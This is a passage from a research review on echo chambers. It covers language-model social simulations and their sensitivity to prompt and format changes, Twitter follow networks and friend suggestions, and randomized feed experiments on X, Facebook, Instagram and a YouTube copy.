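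The stubbornness ρ lies between 0.3 and 0.7. If Ana's original stance is +0.6, her ρ is 0.5 and her contacts average 0, her next opinion is 0.3/1.5, or +0.2. Language-model users read what their contacts wrote and respond in words. Every prompt includes the user's own opening statement.

After each round, the simulation discards all links and connects every user to the five others whose expressed opinions are closest to that user's original stance. This resembles the version of global rewiring that replaces all of a user's leaders at once, but it compares opinions instead of tastes.

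Jiang and colleagues ran 540 simulations, covering nine mixtures of formula-driven and language-model users on three types of starting network. Like-minded communities formed in every mixture. Modularity exceeded the average for shuffled networks by 0.42 when all users followed the formula and by 0.22 when all were language models. Even after the network had settled, language-model users replaced about 9% of their links per round, compared with 1% for formula-driven users.

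The type of starting network made no detectable difference, and Jiang and colleagues conclude that the connection rule causes the echo chambers. That is almost certainly true of this simulation, but the design makes any other finding unlikely, because the rule erases the starting network after one round and then links everyone to the people closest to their own stance. The study tests only this rule, so it can't show how much a less selective one would weaken the echo chambers.

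The evidence that the starting network doesn't matter is also limited. Jiang and colleagues tested for equivalence using a penalty for users' disagreement with their contacts and distance from their original stances, divided by the lowest penalty possible on the same links. The starting networks were equivalent on this ratio only when all users followed the formula. In the other mixtures tested, the differences were not significant, but the results were too variable to rule out a meaningful effect.

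The cost ratio was 5.56 for language-model users and 1.14 for formula-driven users. About half of the gap came from language-model users leaving their original positions, which also made them less polarized, with a variance of 0.30 compared with 0.60.

In the simulation by Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues, the language-model users moved toward the extremes instead. The two simulations use different language models, topics and links, but the difference in their prompts may matter most. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier work by Chuang and colleagues in which networks of language-model users drifted toward agreement unless the researchers induced confirmation bias. Neither team ran its simulation with the other's prompt, so the cause remains unclear.

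### How far small changes move the results

A robustness audit checks whether a simulation's conclusions hold when its details change. In a May 2026 audit, Ye and colleagues doubled the number of posts each user saw from five to ten. Same-stance sorting, measured as the assortativity of reposts and replies, rose from 0.247 to 0.277. The researchers kept every stance and link fixed, so the increase came only from users reacting to different posts.

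This might be reported as growing polarization if a simulation measured nothing else. The increase was also uncertain because the audit tested several settings without adjusting for the number of tests.

In October, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, using paired runs and correcting for multiple tests, and the result didn't reappear. The table shows how much each change altered sorting in four language models.

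| Change | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten posts per feed instead of five | +0.001 | +0.010 | +0.015 | +0.008 |
| Memory of four rounds instead of two | −0.009 | +0.063 | +0.080 | +0.092 |
| 50% chance of being active per round instead of 30% | +0.068 | +0.103 | +0.108 | +0.107 |
| User profile in prose instead of a bullet list | −0.194 | −0.002 | −0.035 | −0.023 |

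The May result came from GPT-5.2. In the later paper, the 95% interval for the effect of feed size with that model runs from −0.018 to +0.021, which excludes the increase of 0.030 found in May. Neither paper explains the discrepancy. User activity had no significant effect in May but increased sorting with all four models in the later paper.

Rewriting the profile had the largest effect, but mainly in GPT-5.2. Given the bullet-list and prose versions of a profile, that model chose the same kind of action 99.7% of the time, but the same person to repost or reply to only 55% of the time. Both versions contain the same facts, but the list gives the stance as a number with a key, while the prose states it in words, which may explain part of the difference.

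The result also depends on the measure. With DeepSeek, the prose profile raised the share of reposts and replies that stayed within stance groups by seven percentage points, but it did not raise assortativity, which adjusts for chance. Both measures count an angry reply to an opponent as contact between stance groups.

Repeated interaction can enlarge such differences. Ye and colleagues also had models play a ten-round game in which each player could cooperate or exploit the other. Against fixed strategies, changing the profile from prose to bullets shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 percentage points. When two copies played each other, the same change lowered cooperation from 98% to 23%. An earlier DeepSeek model shifted less when playing a copy of itself than against fixed strategies. Testing single replies therefore can't show how stable a whole simulated network will be.

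### What a sound study should vary and report

Some changes to a simulation represent real differences between societies, such as how many like-minded contacts people start with. If a result depends on these differences, researchers should claim it only for the conditions where it holds. Other changes, such as formatting text as bullets instead of prose, have no real-world counterpart. Ye and colleagues argue that a conclusion that depends on them reflects how the simulation was implemented.

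Researchers also need to decide before the runs which results would uphold the claim. Ye and colleagues had not set a threshold for when an echo chamber is present, so they rated their October result on that question as inconclusive.

*EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues, 2026) recommends changing one component at a time and recording which hypothesis each run tests. The paper's software saves the full settings, random seeds and a log of every action, so others can trace a published claim to the runs behind it.

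For a study of rewiring, the most useful additions would be:

- At least one other connection rule, including random replacement, so that the study can measure the effect of the rule.
- A prompt that doesn't mention reinforcement or pushback, and several wordings of each user's profile.
- More than one family of language model.
- Several samples of users. Jiang and colleagues used the same 50 people for all 270 runs on each topic, so their margins of error don't show how much the results would vary with other people.
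- A comparison at equal numbers of posts read, with sorting reported separately for reposts and replies.

Testing every combination would be too expensive for most teams, so Ye and colleagues suggest matching the checks to the claim, from light ones for a study that only generates hypotheses to the strictest for one that recommends a policy. Even a result that passes all of these checks only describes how language models behave. Experiments on real users are needed to find out whether people react the same way.

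## Whom people follow on real platforms and what friend suggestions change

The rewiring models assume that people end up linked to those most like them. Twitter data partly support this, but where users lived predicted their links better than the party they supported did. Studies show that friend suggestions can reshape a network for years, though they don't always sort people politically.

### Who follows whom on Twitter

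Quintana-Mathé, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Who Follows Whom?*, matched 1.05 million Twitter accounts to US voter records and collected the 17.5 million follow links among them between September 2020 and January 2021. The records gave users' age, sex and place of residence and, in 30 states, their party registration. To cover all states, the researchers mainly used the data supplier's estimate of how likely each person was to support the Democrats.

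Earlier studies usually inferred people's politics from their activity on Twitter. This method mostly captured politically active users, who are more partisan than other users, so it probably made follow links look more divided than they were.

The table shows how many times as likely two users were to be linked when they shared a characteristic as when they didn't. The figures adjust for differences between groups in size, number of people followed and number of followers. The last column also holds the other characteristics constant, including location.

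| Two users who are | One characteristic at a time | All characteristics together |
|---|---|---|
| Both Democrats | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Both Republicans | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Both Black | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| Both Hispanic | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| Both Asian | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| Both white | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Of the same sex | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| In the same state | not given | 4.0 |

In a population with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, a factor of 1.7 would mean that about 63 of every 100 people a Democrat followed were Democrats, compared with 50 by chance. Age mattered more, with two users of the same age twice as likely to be linked as a 25-year-old and a 35-year-old.

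Besides state borders, the best measure of location was the number of people who live closer to a user than the other person does. Each tenfold increase in this number made a link 45% less likely. If ten million people live closer to Ana than Ben does, she is about a sixth as likely to follow him as she would be if only 10,000 did. (The study's text gives a tenth, which doesn't match its coefficient.) Distance in kilometers added nothing once the researchers accounted for this number. Two users within 160 km of Helena, Montana, were 23 times as likely to have a link as two within 160 km of the Empire State Building, presumably because people in Montana have far fewer neighbors to choose from.

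Party alone explained very little of who followed whom. It scored 0.025 on a scale where zero means a model predicts no better than chance. Age, race and sex together scored 0.097. Adding party and the two location measures raised this to 0.224, so most of the variation remained unexplained.

Location also accounted for part of the sorting by party. Americans often live near people who vote as they do, so following locals means following more people from one's own party. Quintana-Mathé and colleagues estimate that geography explains 43% of Democrats' tendency to follow one another and 30% of Republicans'. An operator might want to give new users local accounts to follow, since they have no ratings to match on. That would probably show them relevant news quickly, but it would also bring residential segregation into the network.

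People with only a weak preference for their own party can still follow mostly its members. Among users who followed at least ten others in the sample, 88% of Democrats followed a group that was at least half Democrats. Much of this is because Democrats made up 54% of the sample and had more followers on average. Sorting was also stronger among Democrats who tweeted about the 2020 election and among Republicans who did so more than 50 times. An average over all users can therefore hide echo chambers among the people who post most about politics.

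The study covers links at one point in time, so it can't show what caused them. It also leaves out news outlets and other organizations, and includes only 3.3% of these users' links. Errors in the party estimates could make sorting look weaker than it was. When the researchers used party registration instead, Republicans showed a stronger preference for one another, but the overall results were similar.

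Quintana-Mathé and colleagues believe that people mostly follow accounts for their content and that similarity in age, race or party is a by-product. Their results are a reason not to treat party as the main thing that links reflect. But they had no data on topics, so their results don't test whether people find others who share their tastes, as users do in the rewiring models. The results also don't show whom people unfollow, which matters because selective unfollowing produces echo chambers in the model by Sasahara and colleagues.

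### What "Who to Follow" did to Twitter

Twitter began suggesting accounts to users on July 30, 2010, in a box called "Who to Follow." Twitter engineers Gupta, Goel and colleagues report in *WTF* that the feature came to create millions of links a day.

*The Effect of Recommendations on Network Structure* (Su, Sharma and Goel, 2016) compares the four weeks before Twitter launched friend suggestions with the four weeks after they had reached all users. New links rose 22%, from 7.7 million to 9.5 million a day. Twitter released no other major product at the time, so the suggestions very probably caused the increase. The launch also led to more closed triangles and more one-way links.

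The rate at which accounts gained followers rose most for popular accounts. It rose by 50% for accounts with 100,000 or more followers and by roughly 15% for those with fewer than 10,000.

Su and colleagues trace this partly to how the system found candidates, which was often among the accounts followed by the people a user follows. They model a suggestion as two random steps along follow links. In a network with randomly arranged links, an account's chance of being suggested is almost exactly proportional to its number of followers, so an account with 1,000 followers is suggested about 100 times as often as one with ten. Without suggestions, popular accounts also gained followers faster, but less than in proportion to how many they already had, so the suggestions favored them more than ordinary growth did. Users were also much more likely to accept a suggestion if the account was popular,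 perhaps because they recognized the name.

Local rewiring searches the same neighborhood, so its candidates will also include popular accounts more often, but it then picks the most similar candidate. A variant that needs less computation picks a random leader of the user's best leader. It should favor popular accounts more strongly because it doesn't compare the candidates for similarity.

Four weeks may be too short to judge the effect on inequality. In simulations from *Delayed and Indirect Impacts of Link Recommendations* (2023), friend-of-friend suggestions could make follower counts more equal at first but much less equal in the long run. Some effects persisted after the suggestions stopped, because the links they had created influenced which links formed next.

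The launch data also can't show how much suggestions change the makeup of one person's network. *An Experimental Study of Structural Diversity in Social Networks* (2019) tested this by varying which accounts Twitter suggested to new users, aiming to change how similar those accounts were to one another. The test groups' networks differed significantly among users who followed all 20 suggestions, but hardly differed among users who ended up following 30 accounts, because these users had added accounts of their own choosing.

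This experiment is stronger evidence of causation than the launch study, but people who accept every suggestion probably differ from other newcomers. The automatic rewiring system treats everyone as if they accepted every suggestion, so its choice of candidates should affect a typical user more than Twitter's did.

### Dense networks with mixed politics

In *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms*, Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2024) tested where Twitter's friend suggestions would lead a user who accepted every one. Before the 2022 US midterm elections, they created 20 automated accounts. Each began by following one Senate candidate, a Democrat for half the accounts and a Republican for the other half.

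Half of the accounts then followed everyone "Who to Follow" suggested except advertisers. The others ignored the suggestions and followed people their leaders had retweeted, which the researchers call social endorsement. Both groups followed new accounts twice a day for three to eight weeks. Each account stopped when it had as many leaders as the median user in a sample of the same candidate's real followers. That sample also served as a comparison group.

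In the table, density is the share of possible links among an account's leaders that exist. The last column gives the share of those leaders' election-week tweets that were about false or misleading election claims.

| Starting candidate and method | Leaders on the candidate's side | Density | Reciprocity | Misleading election tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrat, suggestions | 41% | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.08% |
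| Democrat, retweets | 51% | 0.07 | 0.61 | 0.07% |
| Democrat, real followers | 47% | not measured | not measured | 0.11% |
| Republican, suggestions | 20% | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.21% |
| Republican, retweets | 79% | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.74% |
| Republican, real followers | 43% | not measured | not measured | 0.62% |

The suggestions led to closely connected groups of accounts, as many simulations would predict. But these networks were politically less uniform than those built from retweets, especially for accounts that started with a Republican. An auditor who looked only at density and reciprocity would have missed this and suspected an echo chamber.

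Following a less uniform set of accounts doesn't necessarily mean more contact with opponents. Duskin and colleagues labeled an account left-leaning or right-leaning only if at least 80% of its election retweets came from one side, and called the rest neutral. They report an E-I index as evidence of more links across party lines, but five of its six values match what the formula gives when neutral accounts count as the other side. The index therefore mostly repeats the second column of the table. Two accounts that started with a Republican did cross over, eventually following more left-leaning than right-leaning accounts.

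The audit has data on both suggestions and links. Its data on exposure cover only what leaders posted, not what appeared in the feed. Matched accounts started from the same candidate and differed only in how they grew, so differences between their networks can be attributed to the growth method. But each group had only four or five usable accounts, and a chance choice in the first days could affect everything that followed. The accounts also never liked or posted anything, so Twitter had no reactions to learn from.

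Copying retweets is a partisan way to find leaders, particularly among Republicans in this audit, and almost any other method might look moderate beside it. The results therefore don't show that suggestions make real people's networks more mixed. Real followers fell between the two methods, which suggests that both the algorithm and users' own choices shape their networks.

### Adding suggested links to a real network

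The audit tested one company's algorithm without access to its workings. In *Analysis of Echo Chamber Formation by Friend Recommendation*, Iwanaga and Tajima (2025) instead applied four known algorithms to part of the follow network of X (formerly Twitter). Their sample had 48,000 accounts, 709,000 links and up to 50 posts per account. They used a standard method to divide the accounts into 12 communities.

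They repeatedly measured how divided the network was and added the links that an algorithm suggested. Every user accepted every suggestion, no link disappeared and opinions never changed. The four algorithms choose new leaders for Ana as follows:

- Content similarity picks the user whose content is most like hers.
- Common neighbors picks the user who shares the most contacts with her.
- Adamic-Adar also counts shared contacts, but gives less weight to those who have many links.
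- Personalized SALSA takes a random walk that alternates between following links forward and backward. It might go from Ana to one of her leaders, back to another follower of that leader, and on to someone that follower follows.

All four algorithms raised the network's modularity. Adding links at random would normally lower it, so the rise came from the links the algorithms chose. Under the two algorithms that count shared contacts, modularity rose faster over successive rounds, because each new link inside a community gave its members more contacts in common. The rise did not speed up under content similarity or personalized SALSA.

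Using links to find candidates therefore doesn't by itself set off this acceleration. Personalized SALSA uses only links, yet it drew its suggestions from a wider range of communities than any other method, including content similarity. That may help explain the audit's findings. As Quintana-Mathé and colleagues describe it, Twitter's recommender suggested accounts that were similar to the user or that similar users followed, which is close to what personalized SALSA finds. But suggestions from a wider range of communities don't necessarily cover a wider range of political views.

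The content of people's feeds also became more clustered under all four algorithms, but the clustering did not speed up. Iwanaga and Tajima measured content by the words in posts, which indicate topics better than opinions.

A friend-suggestion algorithm sometimes made the network more divided even when it suggested nobody from the user's own community, because all its suggestions came from a few other communities. An operator who adds candidates from outside a user's community should therefore check how many communities they come from.

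The simulation can show how each algorithm changes the network under its own rules, but not how users would respond or what further effect removing their least similar leaders would have.

### The case for watching friend suggestions

Enikolopov and Petrova (2025), in *Homophily, Social Capital, and Social Trust*, argue that friend suggestions receive too little attention compared with feed-ranking algorithms. They say suggestions have an important influence on how homophilous online networks become, and that high homophily may weaken the ties that hold local communities together.

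A working paper by a group of economists draws evidence from a dispute between Facebook and Google. New Facebook users could once import their email contacts and befriend those already on the site. In November 2010, Google stopped sharing Gmail contacts with Facebook, while users of other email services could still import theirs. The difference lasted until April 2012, when Facebook dropped the feature and switched to algorithmic suggestions. Two Gmail users who joined during that period were therefore less likely to become Facebook friends.

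Enikolopov, Petrova and colleagues (2026), in *Socializing Alone*, used this dispute to compare US counties. In some counties, Gmail was popular both locally and in distant, dissimilar counties, but not in similar ones. Residents of these counties mainly lost friendships with people in the dissimilar counties, so their remaining friendships leaned toward similar places. In other counties, the effect was the opposite.

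A county that the dispute pushed toward similar places by one standard deviation had homophily about 0.31 standard deviations higher in 2016. The difference was nearly the same in 2020, eight years after the dispute ended. The researchers controlled for email use before November 2010, and a placebo test using that earlier email data found no significant effect on the outcomes they studied. This is good evidence that the change in suggestions caused the lasting difference.

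However, the measure records friendships between similar counties rather than similar people, and two friends from similar counties can still disagree. The dispute shows that the way a site helps newcomers find friends can have effects for years. But it affected suggestions of people users already knew, so it doesn't test an algorithm that searches for similar strangers.

Higher homophily made people less likely to call themselves strong Democrats or strong Republicans, and made two residents of the same county less likely to vote for the same party. The echo chamber argument would not predict these effects. Enikolopov and colleagues suggest the reason is that people spent less time with their neighbors, who tend to share their politics.

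They also estimate that a one-standard-deviation rise in homophily reduced visits to bars and restaurants by about 25%. The dispute typically raised homophily by less than a third of a standard deviation, which implies a drop of about 8%. If these estimates are right, an operator who measured only polarization would have found no problem, even though people were going out less.

### Friends, ranking and clicks

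The range of political news a user sees can narrow at three stages: which friends they have, which of their friends' posts the feed shows them and which posts they click. In *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook*, Bakshy, Messing and Adamic (2015) found that people's own choices limited their exposure to opposing news more than the feed's ranking did. The 2023 study of 208 million Facebook users mentioned earlier also found narrowing at each stage.

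Both studies measure exposure, which the studies of follow links can't. But they compare stages of a working system without changing any of them, so they can't show what people would have seen under a different algorithm.

The comparison can also attribute an algorithm's effects to users. Suppose half of all political posts oppose Ana's views, but only 30% of her friends' posts do. The share falls to 27% in her feed and 22% among the posts she clicks. Friends then seem to account for 20 percentage points of the narrowing, ranking for three and clicks for five. But if Facebook had suggested most of her like-minded friends, much of the 20 points would be due to its algorithms. The three points also partly reflect her own earlier choices, because her past clicks influence the ranking.

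Ranking can change the network too. In *Quantifying Echo Chambers and Their Impact on News Engagement*, Shaw (2025) found that a 2018 update to Facebook's algorithm increased both the network's homophily and engagement with news that matched users' views. On X, people kept following accounts they had found through the algorithmic feed, according to a summary of *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. A later comparison of stages would attribute some of these changes to users' choice of friends.

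Whom a user follows can also affect which strangers' posts they see. In 2023, about half of the posts that Twitter considered for its "For you" feed came from accounts the user followed. Quintana-Mathé and colleagues report that the other half had to be posted by someone those accounts followed or liked by one of those accounts. Following a new account could therefore change both halves. This supports Enikolopov and Petrova's argument as it applies to platforms built around following, but the argument is weaker for TikTok, which chooses posts mainly by what people have watched and liked before.

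## Field experiments that change the feed

Researchers need a randomized experiment to find out how a different feed would change what users think or whom they follow. They randomly assign users to different feeds, so the groups start out alike on average and later differences between them come from the feed.

Switching on X's algorithmic feed changed whom people followed and some of their political views. Experiments on Facebook, Instagram and a copy of YouTube found little or no change in views. The experiments changed different things, and none could test what happens when a whole network adapts to a new algorithm.

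### Turning X's algorithm on and off

For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid US users to stay on one of X's two feeds for about seven weeks in summer 2023. The chronological feed showed posts from accounts the user followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed reordered those posts, hid some and added posts from other accounts. X had no part in the study.

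Before the study, about three-quarters of the 4,965 participants used the algorithmic feed, which was the default. The others had chosen the chronological one. Random assignment then moved about half of each group to the other feed. The table shows the four groups' results at the end of the study, in percent.

| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Chronological to algorithmic | Stayed algorithmic | Algorithmic to chronological |
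|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8 | 82.1 | 80.5 | 78.9 |
| Priorities matching Republicans' | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Found investigations of Trump unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| No positive view of Ukraine's president | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
| Conservative accounts followed | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| Political activists followed | 12.0 | 14.4 | 12.5 | 11.8 |

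Switching the algorithm on made a statistically significant difference in every row but the last. Switching it off made none.

Switching the algorithm on made answers to the questions about policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations more conservative overall, enough to move someone from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile. Costa calls such changes small but meaningful in *Does X's Algorithm Push Politics to the Right?*, a summary for Bocconi University. About 15% of participants said they had not kept to their assigned feed most of the time, so the effect on those who did was probably slightly larger.

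Party loyalty didn't change, and neither did affective polarization (hostility between supporters of opposing parties). The shift in views seemed to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats hardly moved, but the sample was too small to establish this. If the pattern is real, the parties' supporters moved slightly further apart on the issues, which measures of loyalty and hostility wouldn't show.

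### How new links could outlast the algorithm

Gauthier and colleagues suggest that switching the algorithm off had no effect because it had already changed whom people followed. They used a browser extension to record the first 100 posts that some participants would see on each feed. Political activists wrote 27% of the posts on the algorithmic feed and 22% of those on the chronological feed, while news organizations wrote 11% and 27%, respectively. People who discover an activist through the algorithm may start following them, and would then still see the activist's posts on the chronological feed after the algorithm is switched off.

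The extension data support the first half of this explanation. At the end of the study, the chronological feeds of people who had spent seven weeks using the algorithmic feed contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who hadn't. Since the chronological feed shows posts only from followed accounts, the algorithm had evidently changed which accounts people followed.

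The direct data on follow links are more limited. Gauthier and colleagues had lists of followed accounts for 2,387 participants, only 556 of whom had begun on the chronological feed. They collected the lists only after the experiment, so they couldn't check whether the groups had followed similar accounts beforehand. The extension data again offer some reassurance, because the groups' chronological feeds didn't differ before the experiment. But only 784 people ran the extension at that point, and most of them presumably started on the algorithmic feed.

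It is unclear what the rise from 8.0% to 11.7% measures. The paper's text describes it as the share of users who follow any conservative account. With 556 people, a yes-or-no measure would have a margin of error of about five percentage points, but the paper reports one of just over three. The figures fit better as the average share of a user's followed accounts that are conservative, which is how one of the paper's charts labels them. If so, someone following 200 accounts would follow about 23 conservative ones after seven weeks on the algorithmic feed, compared with 16 otherwise.

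The result could also be partly due to chance. The researchers tested ten kinds of account, and the strongest result, for conservative activists, had a p-value of 0.010. A strict correction for ten tests would require 0.005 or lower. That correction is too harsh for measures that overlap this much, but the finding needs to be repeated with a larger sample.

The second half of the explanation is that users follow activists because of the algorithm and keep following them after leaving it, but nobody observed this. The evidence is that, among people who had used the algorithmic feed before the study, those who left it ended up following about as many conservative accounts as those who stayed. This would happen if people rarely unfollow anyone, but also if the algorithm had never affected whom these users followed.

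If the algorithm's effects last, people who have just spent seven weeks on it should resemble its long-term users. In the table, the two groups do have similar political views. For example, 40.9% of the new users and 41.0% of the long-term users did not view Ukraine's president positively. The new users followed more conservative accounts, but the gap is small enough to be chance. This comparison isn't randomized, because people had chosen their original feeds. Users of the chronological feed were older and better educated, and used X more for news. Adjusting for such differences didn't remove the contrast between switching the algorithm on and switching it off, but people who choose their own settings may also differ in ways the survey didn't cover.

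Experiments that took people off Facebook also fit the explanation. Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018 that reduced political polarization. People who leave a platform stop seeing posts from the accounts they follow as well as posts the algorithm picks, though they also have more time for other things.

### A political tilt, not sorting by taste

In the X experiment, the feed led users to follow more conservative accounts but didn't significantly change how many liberal accounts they followed. This shows a feed rewiring a network in one political direction, but it doesn't show users being sorted by taste, or even by opinion. Sorting by opinion would have led liberals to follow more liberals and conservatives to follow more conservatives.

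The main follow results combine users of all parties, so they may mask some sorting. Following the additional conservative accounts would have made Republicans' links more like-minded but Democrats' links more mixed.

The data on what people saw are also inconclusive, since an audit could show a weaker or a stronger echo chamber for Democrats depending on which posts it counted. The algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts from 5.4% to 9.3% for Democrats, and from 52.4% to 54.2% for Republicans and independents, so Democrats saw proportionally more from the other side. But among posts by activists, the algorithm favored each user's own side.

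The conservative tilt is specific to X in 2023. It may have come from the company's choices or from selecting posts that get reactions; posts on the algorithmic feed had almost five times as many likes. An earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm favored right-wing content before Elon Musk bought the company.

The experiment gives people building rewiring systems randomized evidence that ranking can change links. On X, those links last until a user removes them, but automatic rewiring would replace some sooner.

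### Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election

Academics worked with researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to run several experiments around the 2020 US presidential election. Meta agreed not to block publication, and the lead academic authors had the final say over the analysis.

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave some users a chronological feed instead of the default algorithmic one. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). Users with chronological feeds spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends and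 from sources with politically mixed audiences. After three months, their political knowledge, their positions on issues and their hostility to the other party hadn't changed significantly.

A related experiment removed all reshared posts from some Facebook users' feeds. Resharing is Facebook's nearest equivalent to the forwarding in the rewiring models. These users saw much less political news and knew less about current events, but Princeton SPIA reports no change in their political attitudes.

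Nyhan, Settle and colleagues tested the echo chamber argument more directly in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023). They first measured what US adults saw on Facebook. The median user got 50.4% of their content from like-minded friends, Pages and groups, and 14.7% from sources on the other side. About one user in five got more than three-quarters from like-minded sources.

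The experiment then moved posts from like-minded sources down the feeds of some of its 23,377 participants for three months. These sources made up 36.2% of what the treated group saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group. The share from opposing sources was only 7.2 percentage points higher, while the share from sources that leaned neither way was 10.3 points higher. People were connected to few accounts on the other side, and an algorithm that only reorders posts can't show views that none of a user's connections post.

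Treated users were also more likely to react to each like-minded post they still saw and less likely to react to each opposing one. A system that learns from reactions would therefore start showing them more like-minded posts again.

The treatment had no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party and how extreme people's views were. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations. They also tested for effects in particular groups, such as people with extreme views or very like-minded feeds, and none of the 272 tests was significant.

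The change in political content was smaller than it appears from the percentages. The researchers classified sources, not posts, so a like-minded friend's holiday photos counted as like-minded content. The average treated user saw 51 fewer like-minded posts a day, but only about 7% of what the median user saw was political. By a rough calculation, three or four of the 51 were political.

### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

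Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a website that resembled YouTube and used its videos and recommendations. They ran four experiments with 8,883 people in total. In three of them, participants watched a first video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more, each from a list of four options. A balanced system offered two videos from each side of the issue, while a slanted system offered three from the same side as the video they had just watched and one from the other.

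This was a mild filter bubble, because a viewer who picked the opposing option would next see three videos from that side. Someone who started with a liberal video and chose at random would pick liberal videos about 62% of the time, compared with 50% under the balanced system.

The slanted recommendations raised the share of liberal videos that liberals chose by six percentage points and lowered the share that conservatives chose by 12, but they hardly changed what people thought. Views shifted significantly in only one of the three experiments, where slanted recommendations about the minimum wage made conservatives 0.03 points more conservative on a scale from 0 to 1. The shift was 0.05 points for moderates who began with a conservative video.

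The experiments could have detected larger effects. Under the slanted system, moderates who started with a conservative video ended with slightly more conservative views than those who started with a liberal one. In the fourth experiment, participants watched fixed sequences of videos. Sequences that grew more extreme had no more effect on views than those that didn't.

The average session lasted 23 minutes. The site didn't adapt its recommendations to users' viewing history, and users didn't follow one another. Liu and colleagues therefore tested whether a short run of one-sided videos persuades people, not whether a feed and a network reinforce each other over months.

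### Moving hostile posts up or down

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed the tone of people's feeds on X rather than the balance between political sides. Their browser extension reordered the algorithmic feed as posts loaded, without the company's help. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as animosity toward the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties, and posts with at least four counted as hostile.

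The 1,256 participants were Democrats and Republicans who used X during the 2024 presidential campaign. For three days, they saw their normal feeds. For the next seven, the extension pushed hostile posts far down some participants' feeds. For others, it added hostile posts that were in line with their own politics. Control groups kept their normal feeds.

Participants then rated the other party's supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who had seen fewer hostile posts gave ratings 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who had seen more gave ratings 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Piccardi and colleagues equate these shifts with about three years of change in US public opinion. The margins of error are wide enough that the true effects could be close to zero or about twice as large. But the two effects went in opposite directions, as predicted, and ratings that participants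 gave inside the feed during the week showed the same pattern.

Adding hostile posts may have a stronger effect than removing them. The extension cut exposure to hostile posts by 91% in one experiment and raised it by only 23% in the other, yet ratings moved by similar amounts. Based on averages for the normal feed, those changes are about 15 fewer posts a day and four more. The difference in effect per post could be chance, but Nyhan and colleagues raise a similar possibility. They chose to reduce like-minded content rather than increase it, partly for ethical reasons, and note that increasing it might worsen polarization more than reducing it helps.

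The extension didn't change anyone's links, and the study didn't test whether people followed different accounts afterward. The study shows that the tone of posts can change how people feel about the other side, but it doesn't show that hearing mainly from one's own side has this effect.

### Why the results differ

| Change to the feed | Length | Effect on views |
|---|---|---|
| X: algorithm switched on | 7 weeks | Policy views became more conservative, no change in hostility |
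| X: algorithm switched off | 7 weeks | None detected |
| Facebook and Instagram: algorithm switched off | 3 months | None detected |
| Facebook: fewer posts from like-minded sources | 3 months | None detected |
| Copy of YouTube: slanted recommendations | 23 minutes on average | Very small, in one experiment of three |
| X: hostile posts moved down or up | 7 days | About two degrees warmer or colder toward the other party |

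The results for switching an algorithm off agree across platforms. On X, the effect appeared only among people who had not been using the algorithm. The Meta experiments had no such group, because the algorithmic feed was the default on both Meta platforms, so their results don't rule out that the algorithm had already influenced users. Munger, a political scientist who writes the newsletter *Never Met a Science*, similarly argues that even an experiment this large couldn't vary the platform's history.

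However, Nyhan and colleagues found no sign that their treatment's effect depended on how long people had used Facebook. If years of past exposure had hidden the effect, one might expect newer users to have reacted more.

What the researchers changed probably matters more than how long the experiments lasted. A week of reordering hostile posts changed how people felt, while three months of fewer like-minded posts did not. In the experiment by Nyhan and colleagues, treated users saw about one fewer uncivil post a day, whereas the extension on X removed perhaps 15 hostile ones. The studies define such posts differently, but the gap is large. Walter Quattrociocchi, an expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation*, likewise concludes that changing people's ideological exposure often does little, while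 targeting animosity has a measurable effect.

The measured effect also depends on how soon researchers ask. Piccardi and colleagues measured feelings during the experiment and the day after it. Changes to the feed raised or lowered the anger and sadness participants reported while using it, but not in the later survey. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, users rated their feelings after each post. Posts chosen by an engagement-based algorithm made them feel more negative about their political opponents than posts from a chronological feed did. Such reactions may fade before a survey conducted weeks later.

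A study can miss an effect entirely because of the outcomes it measures. The X study would have found nothing if it had measured only party loyalty and hostility. Nyhan and colleagues measured several attitudes by whether people moved toward their own party's positions. If an algorithm made everyone slightly more conservative, Republicans would move toward their party's positions and Democrats away from theirs, and the two shifts could cancel out in the average.

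X is much more political than Facebook. About half of the posts in the feeds that Gauthier and colleagues recorded were political, compared with about 7% of what the median Facebook user saw in 2020. The researchers classified posts differently, but the same change to a feed's algorithm would affect far more political posts on X.

### What a trial on individuals can't detect

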